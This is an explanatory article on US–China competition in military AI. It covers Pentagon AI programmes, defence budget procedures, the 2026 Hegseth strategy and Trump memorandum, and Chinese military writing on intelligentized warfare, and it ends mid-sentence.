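# US–China competition in military AI and the push for larger defence budgets

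## Military AI, defence budgets and the idea of an arms race

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and officials in each country point to the other as a reason to hurry. Military AI ranges from chatbots that draft personnel forms to software that proposes targets and weapons that select their own. President Donald Trump has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion in defence spending for fiscal 2027, about 50% more than the year before, and supporters cite China's progress to justify the request. Many people call this competition an AI arms race, but others dispute the term.

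### What armed forces use AI for

Most military use of AI is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform where its staff can use commercial chatbots. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Much of this use is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

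Intelligence analysis is closer to combat. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as software that searched drone video for 38 classes of objects. That year, the Department of Defense presented the project as relief for analysts, who could not keep up with millions of hours of footage.

A decision-support system goes further by combining data from many sources and suggesting targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed out of the original project. Commanders can ask it for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the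 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that this was ten times what had been possible before. The software cannot account for the whole increase, because the number of aircraft and missiles on hand also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day.

Most people picture autonomous weapons when they hear "military AI". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An example would be a drone sent to destroy any air-defence radar along a stretch of coast, which finds a radar and dives on it without anyone approving that particular target. A "fire and forget" missile also steers itself, but a person has chosen its target, so the *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons from the Congressional Research Service,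 Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists it as semi-autonomous. Human-supervised weapons select targets themselves while an operator watches and can call them off. As of March 2026, senior Pentagon officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed any fully autonomous weapon, or was trying to. The directive does not cover cyber tools, such as a program that searches an enemy's network for a way in, even when they act on their own.

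### Funding, buying and fielding

Funding a system, buying it and fielding it are separate events, sometimes years apart, but claims about who is ahead often conflate them. Congress funds a system when it gives the Pentagon legal authority to spend money on it, the Pentagon buys it when it signs a contract, and the military fields it only when operational units have it.

Contract values, actual spending and the systems in use can differ widely. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, were worth "up to" $200 million each, which is a ceiling rather than an amount spent. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects in late 2023, with much of that portfolio still in testing. Systems can also be in wide use before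 they have stable funding. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct operations in a given region, was already using the Maven Smart System in March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

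Outsiders mostly see what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy through published contract notices, and what hardware they choose to display. The PLA answers to the Communist Party. The Star's *The AI race* describes uncrewed vehicles in the Beijing parade of September 2025. The parade proves that such vehicles exist, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many units have them or how well they work.

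### How the two countries decide what to spend

The US president starts the budget process by sending Congress a request, due around the first Monday in February, for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The request is only a proposal, because under the Constitution no money can leave the Treasury until Congress appropriates it by law.

Congress then works on two kinds of bill at once. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, which sets defence policy and recommends amounts. It has passed every year for more than six decades and is usually a fair guide to what Congress will fund, but it "does not provide budget authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject. Headlines about Congress passing a defence bill worth hundreds of billions of dollars often refer to this act, which does not itself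 provide the money. For AI, the NDAA matters more for its rules. The act for fiscal 2025, for instance, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The money comes from the appropriations committees, in one bill for most of the Pentagon and another for military construction. Bringing such a bill to a final vote in the Senate can take 60 of the 100 votes, so the majority party normally needs some support from the minority. When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, which continues funding at roughly the previous rate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations explains. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a continuing resolution or a shutdown, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations,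 Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026). Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates without a specific exception, which is a particular problem for AI, where most programmes are new.

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by simple majority instead of 60 votes, once the House and Senate have agreed on a budget resolution. Republicans used the procedure in July 2025 to give defence about $157 billion, which the Pentagon may commit at any time up to fiscal 2029. The fiscal 2027 request relies on reconciliation for $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion, so the president's announced total depends on a bill that Congress can decline to write. A president can also ask for a supplemental, an extra appropriation that usually pays for a war or an emergency.

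China publishes little detail about its defence budget. Each March the Finance Ministry submits a draft budget to the National People's Congress, the country's largely ceremonial legislature, with a single total for defence and no programme lines. The 2026 figure was about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), a rise of 7 per cent, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026). The US defence budget, by contrast, is available online in enough detail to show the price of a single M-4 carbine, according to The Strategist's *The known unknowns of China's defence budget*. Chinese data stop at three broad accounts: personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment. These appear only irregularly, in defence white papers and reports to the United Nations. The most recent breakdown that CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* could find was for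 2022, when equipment took 36.6 per cent. The official total also leaves out some military research and parts of the space programme.

China's budget does not show how much it spends on military AI. US disclosure is also limited. About 70 per cent of the reconciliation money in the fiscal 2027 request would go to defence-wide accounts, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon has published little about what that money would do.

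### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by rival states in which each side's increases respond to the other's. Neither fast growth nor rivalry is enough on its own. Two hostile countries, for example, may both buy drones because they saw what drones could do in a war elsewhere.

The security dilemma is the standard explanation of how cautious governments end up in an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Jervis (1978) explained that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a big navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the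 British government intended. When Germany built a strong fleet in turn, the British believed it could only be meant for use against them.

Jervis found the logic of a race in a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memo recommended building, because building could at worst waste money, while waiting could give Russia an advantage. Russian planners could have reasoned the same way. Jervis pointed out that the memo's writer had never considered the possibility that neither country would build.

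Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends above all on how much harm a state would suffer if it fell behind its rival. A state that can survive its rival's head start can afford to wait and watch, but otherwise it has to assume the worst. He cited the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Russian lead and advocates thought a Russian lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Much of today's argument about military AI is likewise about how bad it would be to come second.

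### From Project Maven to Replicator

Both governments were writing AI plans before either had much AI in the field. The Obama administration published a research strategy in October 2016. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the Pentagon had to move much faster on AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He did not name them, though within a year the main US security strategies had made China a central concern. The project's first job was to process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted at the time that it reached the battlefield quickly, whereas most defence programmes take years or decades. Maven was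 justified by competition with one set of rivals but first used against another, which makes it hard to infer motives from the programme itself.

China's State Council, its cabinet, released a national AI plan three months after Work's memo. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and acknowledges that China lags behind the developed countries. It aims to match the leading countries by 2020 and to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is mostly about industry and public services. It includes defence as one use among several, calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results, and treats the developed world in general as China's rival.

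In *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a defence white paper published by the State Council Information Office in July 2019, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and declared that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term, *zhinenghua*, is usually translated as "intelligentized" and refers to the form of war that the PLA expects AI to bring, after the mechanized and the informatized (networked, data-driven) forms. The government also acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, faced a growing technological gap and "still lags far behind" the leading militaries. CSIS's *China's New 2019 Defense White Paper* (2019) interprets the white paper as a response to the US strategies of 2017 and 2018, which had singled China out.

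In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative. She said China had more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would counter that mass "with mass of our own", using cheap autonomous craft that commanders could accept losing. The target was to field several thousand of them within 18 to 24 months. Hicks did not ask Congress for new money in fiscal 2024. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she planned to use existing funds and authorities because she saw the obstacle as the long gap between a working prototype and mass production. China was the stated reason for the initiative, but Hicks also drew on what small drones had done in Ukraine.

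### Three views of the competition

People who agree on this history draw opposite lessons from it. The US government and its supporters argue that moving quickly is safer, because a country that falls behind in military AI is more likely to be attacked or coerced. Their critics think the race itself is the danger, because each side, afraid of being second, will field systems that it has not properly tested and does not fully control. Others say that two large militaries are simply adopting a general-purpose technology at the same time, much of it for administrative work, and that calling this an arms race mainly helps people who want a bigger budget.

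Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much each country really spends on military AI and whether one side's increases follow the other's. The two countries' motives are harder to establish. The security dilemma describes states that would be content to leave things as they are, but China's government has refused to rule out force over Taiwan, and Americans who think it means to use that force see little point in restraint. It is also unclear who leads. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the South China Morning Post in early 2026 that she did not think anyone was really confident of a US lead in military AI. Another dispute is whether haste has already weakened testing and human control or only threatens to. The sharpest disagreement is over whether the two governments could agree on limits at all, when much of what they would be limiting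 is software that neither will let the other inspect.

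## The US government's case for speed

The Trump administration made its case for moving quickly on military AI in two 2026 documents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first, a six-page strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), on 9 January. President Trump signed the second, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, on 5 June. Hegseth wrote mostly about pace, while Trump gave more room to testing and accountability. Both treated slow adoption as a danger in its own right, and Hegseth called it the greater danger.

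### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its operators intend, but Hegseth did not define the word. In the speech that launched the strategy, printed in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the line comes right after a complaint about committees that take months or years to act, so he could partly have meant agreement among offices. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, where it concerns the AI systems themselves, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

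The plan centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth did not explain. The last two are for office work. GenAI.mil is the chatbot platform, and Enterprise Agents works out how staff can build agents for routine tasks.

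Each of the seven projects has a single leader who reports monthly. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate the first results within six months, but the Pentagon missed that deadline, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* by the policy analysts Kane and Chaudhry (2026). Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow these seven.

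Hegseth also changed the rules around the projects. He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and it passes the rest upward for a decision. In principle it could waive Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy and not a statute. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language, which prevents suppliers from forbidding legal military uses. An office that refused to hand over data had seven days to justify the refusal.

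In the memorandum, the risk of the United States falling behind is almost entirely institutional. Hegseth wrote that the country already leads in military AI and that two decades of operations have given it combat data no other military can replicate, but he feared the Pentagon's own slowness. In the speech he said that it had been running a "peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race", and that a department that never accepts failure never learns. His strategy is the Pentagon's third for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), which suggests that earlier declarations of urgency did not fix the problem.

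### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump's directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. "Adaptation" means taking commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and building it in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Under "assurance", agencies must test systems rigorously and ensure that no company can disable or alter a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. "Accountability" leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for how AI is used, and bars its use for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

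The assurance pillar is more precise than anything in Hegseth's strategy. AI must be reliable, performing as required under given conditions, and robust, holding up outside the conditions its makers intended. It must be controllable, so that people can monitor and correct it, and steerable, which in Trump's memorandum means that people can shape its inner workings so that it pursues the goals they set. That is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. The president therefore required a version of alignment in June, after his defence secretary had told the Pentagon in January to accept imperfect alignment.

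The orders gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and gave him and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Observers in Washington read this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on how the armed forces may use its models.

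NSM-11 replaced NSM-25, President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration said that Biden's version had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. The two memoranda differ less than the administration suggested. NSM-25's full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, already included both harnessing AI for national security and fostering its safety. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found more continuity than change in his essay for Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Trump kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

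Trump also gave the rivalry as a reason. He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the United States down while its competitors kept fielding military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

### The argument in four premises

Neither Hegseth nor Trump laid the argument out step by step, but it depends on four premises:

1. AI will decide wars, because the side that sees, decides and acts faster will beat the slower one.
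2. The rival will not wait. It is already fielding military AI and will carry on whatever the United States does.
3. Armies learn to use AI by using it, so a force that starts late cannot quickly make up the lost experience.
4. A late adopter deters its rival less, and loses more of its own people if war comes.

If all four premises are true, a flawed system in use today can be worth more than a better one that arrives after the war has started. People outside the administration have defended each premise, often with more evidence than the two documents contain.

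The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from Ukraine. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the American writer and technology entrepreneur Ferguson (2026) reports that drones now cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties and that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. He thinks the use of drones will lead almost automatically to the use of AI. He argues that no headquarters can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day by hand, and that a defence against 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles at once has to react faster than people can. Cheap chips also let a drone keep going after jamming has cut its radio link.

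These are good reasons to expect AI to matter a great deal. But most of the numbers are about cheap drones in huge quantities, and Ferguson does not separate out what AI contributed. His other main case, the Iran war, does not fit the premise well. US forces used AI to help find targets very quickly, and Kane and Chaudhry cite 13,000 strikes in 38 days, yet Ferguson judges that the United States lost and blames a shortage of drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to reach 300,000 military drones by 2027, which he puts at a twentieth of Ukrainian production. If he is right, the bottleneck was factory capacity, which a board that waives paperwork does not increase.

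The two memoranda give the least support for the second premise. Neither names China. Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and Trump of "competitors", and neither gave an example, a figure or a source for what these rivals are doing. Some evidence exists elsewhere. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 contract notices for AI-related work that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices are good evidence that the PLA is not waiting, though they don't show that it has fielded what it bought.

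Trump's separate claim about human oversight has much less support. The closest an official has come to backing it is Michael's remark at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, "The adversary has no rules on this. None". As reported in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, he was talking about cyber operations, in which China had used AI agents to break into systems. A state that hacks without restraint may still control its own officers tightly, especially if its army answers to a party. The defence analyst Ruzic, who makes one of the strongest independent cases for speed in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), admits that he deduced his account of China from outward signs because its military institutions are opaque. He does cite two articles by Wang Ronghui in the PLA's newspaper, which he reads as treating the time Western armies spend on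 human review and certification as an opening to attack. That supports the claim that delay is a military disadvantage, but it provides little evidence of how carefully the PLA supervises its own systems.

It is also somewhat odd to use China as the reason to hurry when the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, as Ruzic notes, put the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second. Michael has said that his own attention is much more on other parts of the world, and Breaking Defense's *China threat still drives Pentagon R&E despite counternarcotics focus* reports that he meant China. Ruzic answers that the priorities make no difference here, because slow procurement would hurt the United States against any opponent.

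The third premise, that armies learn by using weapons in combat, is the best supported. Ruzic's main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that loiters over an area and dives on a target. It costs $30,000 to $35,000, and outside trackers had counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. When crews at the front report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak, the manufacturer changes the design within weeks. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while Ruzic puts the adversaries' cycle at six to eighteen months. He argues that controlled tests cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to make the system fail.

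The Foreign Policy Research Institute applies the same argument to peacetime. It argues that the Pentagon has usually been able to invent things but has failed to adopt them, and that the advantage goes to whichever side moves a promising tool fastest "from experiment to trusted, fielded use". This is also why people who think American AI models are better than Chinese ones can still worry. The Cipher Brief puts China's open models three to seven months behind the best American ones, a lead that means little if armed forces need years to adopt any model.

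But armies learn most in combat. Ruzic himself says that Ukraine's system depends on a threat to national survival and cannot be copied in peacetime. A US headquarters that tries out the newest chatbot for a month will learn whether it helps with staff work, but little about how it behaves when an enemy jams it or feeds it false data. China has the same problem. It has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson considers the resulting lack of combat data a severe weakness. Ruzic proposes testing systems with allies who are already at war. He would keep ethics review, but have boards rule within 72 hours instead of six months.

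Commanders tend to feel the fourth premise most strongly. At the Reagan forum, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that the military would have to take "a little bit more legal risk to reduce our physical risk". He wants to fill the approaches to the first island chain, the line of islands off China's coast that includes Taiwan, with uncrewed craft, so that an assault would bring losses too heavy to risk. He also said that humans should keep control of offensive operations, and that the more defensive a task is, the more it should be left to machines. Hegseth's strategy does not make this distinction.

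Paparo's plan would deter China because China could see the drones. Much of what the Pace-Setting Projects would produce is software for planning and targeting, which is harder for China to see, and a rival has to know about an advantage to be deterred by it. Better software could still save American lives in a war, even if it did little to prevent one.

The most recent official version of the argument came on 23 September 2026, hours before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping arrived in the United States. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The phrase fits the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day to pause advanced AI, which would have left China free to carry on, but not his other proposal, that Trump and Xi negotiate a joint pause. Stanley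 was also responding to a debate about how fast companies should build more capable models, and a country could slow that work while still putting existing models to military use.

### Testing as an obstacle and as a requirement

The two documents treat testing differently. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". Trump demanded rigorous "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" for AI systems across the national security agencies.

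The contradiction depends partly on wording. A blocker to testing could be whatever makes testing slow, which nobody would miss. But Hegseth ended the same list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes the tests themselves sound like the obstacle. He also gave the new board the power to waive requirements without having to replace them. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the Pentagon now judges success by how fast it adopts AI, regardless of how well the AI performs. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though he did not ask for any figure on how often the systems make mistakes.

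Defenders of the policy reply that speed and safety need not conflict, and Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring both. Under Biden, a civilian standards agency tested the most advanced models from companies that volunteered. Trump moved the testing into the national security agencies and made assurance a condition of the contract, which gives the government more leverage over suppliers. Some people who usually worry about AI also welcomed the memorandum. Rocco did so in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Horowitz thinks its emphasis on human responsibility is right but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

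Small Wars Journal describes the assumption behind this reply, that testing and deployment can happen at the same time instead of one after the other, as they used to. For some checks this is clearly sensible. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish two that people often lump together. Accreditation establishes whether a program would endanger the network it runs on. It can take twelve to eighteen months, by which time the company may have replaced the model several times, so they would grant provisional approval and keep monitoring. Capability evaluation establishes whether the program does what its supplier claims and how it fails. They would not relax this check, least of all for systems that help choose targets.

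Critics give a better answer than either document. Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many barriers were overdue for removal, but they object to NSPM-11 on practical grounds. Trump made assurance a pillar without assigning the work to an office or funding it, and the AI test range he wanted depends on Congress. They also argue that weak testing slows adoption, since operators refuse tools they do not trust and a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which supports the strategy, takes a similar view. It wants every waiver to come with continuous evaluation and a record that auditors can check, so that programmes do not collapse later because of problems nobody looked for.

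Whether agencies will do this under pressure is less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that competition forces the United States to move faster. They warn that it can also reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. Testing a system during deployment protects troops only if someone is willing to withdraw the system when it fails.

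### What has to be true for the case to hold

Hegseth's trade-off is between the expected losses from delay and from haste, neither of which he estimated. The loss from delay is roughly the chance of a major war during the delay, multiplied by how much worse the United States would do in that war because it had waited. The loss from haste is the total harm from extra errors across every use of the system, in peacetime and smaller wars as well as in a war with China.

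The case for speed depends heavily on how long the delay is. The evidence from Ukraine and Russia is a comparison of weapons programmes that take years with ones that adapt in weeks or months, and it is a strong argument against the old American way of buying weapons. The 30-day rule for new models involves a much smaller difference, between using a model this month and using it after a few months of tests, so someone can think ten-year programmes are hopeless and still want time for those tests.

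The case for speed also requires the US lead to be fragile because, as Jervis argued, a state with a wide margin of safety can wait. Hegseth claimed both a lead and a store of data that nobody can copy, so by his account the United States has some margin. The best reply is that the United States could be ahead in every laboratory and still be behind in the field. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at turning AI into operational tempo. This worry is coherent, and it is also about whether soldiers actually use the tools, so it gives a reason to invest in the testing that makes them trust the tools.

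Errors must also do little enough harm that the military can learn from them. Hegseth gave his speech at SpaceX and praised the company for learning from failure, but a test rocket that explodes usually has nobody aboard. A chatbot that garbles a personnel form also does little harm, because someone notices and fixes the mistake. A system that helps pick targets may kill civilians by mistake, and nobody may trace their deaths back to the software. Hegseth set the same pace for all of these. His argument is convincing for office work, and probably for defence against incoming missiles and drones, where waiting for a human can be fatal, but it is much weaker for software that proposes whom to attack.

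Finally, the case for speed holds only if China's pace does not depend on America's. If Chinese planners speed up because Hegseth does, some of the advantage he hopes for will disappear, and both sides will have accepted more errors without changing their relative positions. Hegseth and Trump both took their competitors' pace as given, much as the British railway memo of 1903 left out the possibility that Russia might not build.

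## How Chinese leaders and military writers see the competition

Chinese leaders treat AI as the next stage in modernizing the PLA, and Chinese military writers see it as a rare chance to catch up with the United States. Many of these writers also think the PLA is behind and that today's AI is too unreliable for much of what they want it to do. In diplomacy, the Chinese government says it does not want an arms race and blames Washington for pushing towards one.

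### What intelligentized warfare means

The Chinese government has never published a definition of intelligentized warfare. *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, gives as typical a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel who teaches at the PLA's National Defence University. Li describes an integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains, in which armies fight with intelligent weapons and matching tactics over a network of connected devices. The cognitive domain is what people perceive and believe, so a faked video that misleads the enemy's public counts as part of the fighting.

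PLA writers are more specific about what AI should do. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA-linked journals and newspapers. The writers mostly want to speed up the kill chain. For sensing, they work on software that recognises ships and aircraft, identifies what an enemy radar is doing, and estimates whether an approaching drone is meant to scout, attack or act as a decoy.

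Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the headquarters opposite Taiwan, propose assigning strikes much as a delivery company assigns orders. Commanders would publish a live list of targets rather than decide in advance which unit strikes which. Software would compare the weapons within reach, estimate the damage each would do, and assign the strikes. Fire from different services would then arrive together without a staff officer having to arrange it.

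Chinese military writers envisage large numbers of cheap drones doing much of the fighting. Major General Zeng Haiqing wants swarms that divide up the work among themselves and attack from so many directions that defences cannot keep up. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to equal crewed ones in number and later to become the main force. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that the university had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Such a test shows that the drones can fly in formation and divide up tasks, but not how they would cope with jamming.

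Chinese strategists think wars between advanced armies will be contests between whole networks of sensors, headquarters and weapons. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that the PLA hopes to win by paralysing the enemy's command centres, supply hubs and strike forces. AI would help it find the weak points. Much of this resembles what the Pentagon wants, and the researchers found PLA requests that looked strikingly similar to the American programme for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the services.

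### The latest official texts

China adopted its five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. In the defence chapter, the government promises to develop unmanned and intelligent forces faster, find ways to counter those of an enemy, and use data better to build an intelligentized military system. It also promises to improve the fast-track "green channels" through which civilian technology reaches the armed forces. According to Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, these promises are new in a five-year plan under Xi. Much of the rest has appeared repeatedly in earlier plans, and Tang reads the repetition as a sign that earlier reforms fell short.

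Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and "gradually build an intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that he also asked for rigorous testing under realistic combat conditions. "Gradually" sounds less urgent than Hegseth's "wartime" language, but in the same speech Xi told the PLA to meet its 2027 modernization goals on time.

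Neither text mentions the United States. ICAS's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, an analysis of the October 2025 draft, notes that America appears in the draft "only through its absence", but also argues that US export controls have entrenched China's push into AI.

Chinese writers often give a different reason for adopting AI, which is that war is changing regardless of what any one country does. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay on the trend towards military AI in the PLA's official newspaper, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances with military uses force changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The PLA has also been studying foreign wars. In April 2026, Loosley's *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (2026) shared a South China Morning Post report on a Chinese military commentary that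 drew lessons from the Iran war and called it "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace AI. By December, the PLA had drawn on the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East to rewrite more than 80% of its official glossary, last revised in 2011, adding terms for drones and for robots that imitate animals, according to 72news.ru's *Китай переписал военный словарь для войн с дронами и ИИ* (2026).

If Chinese planners believe this, then, as Hegseth and Trump assume, they would probably keep adopting military AI even if the United States slowed down. But they are also reacting to what the United States does. In April they were studying an American war in which the Maven Smart System had just shown what AI could do for targeting.

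### Overtaking on the curve

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior official for military science, said in 2017 that AI offered a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve". The phrase compares a period of change to a bend in the road, where a driver who is behind has a better chance of passing than on the straight. The United States has spent decades building aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft and training experienced crews, and China can match these only slowly. If AI changes what wins wars, some of that advantage will matter less.

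PLA writers give several reasons for this hope. Cheap drones could overwhelm a smaller number of expensive weapons, and Wang and colleagues point out that China leads the world in making cheap drones. Software could also make up for some of the PLA's lack of battlefield experience. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wants more than parity and writes of opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries.

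The difficulty is that armies train AI partly on the combat experience the PLA lacks, as Chinese experts are well aware.

### What Chinese experts doubt

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study of Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, gives the most detailed account of their doubts. Bresnick searched China's main academic database for articles that paired terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". He read the 130 relevant articles in full and concentrated on 59 whose authors discussed barriers to developing or using military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had various authors or gave no affiliation.

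Most of the Chinese experts thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, though Bresnick thinks this may be an exaggeration. Many US officials and technology executives were saying at the time that China was overtaking America. Specialists in each country could see their own side's failures up close but learned about the other side mostly from its announcements.

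The obstacles they described were partly technical and partly the ordinary problems of a large bureaucracy:

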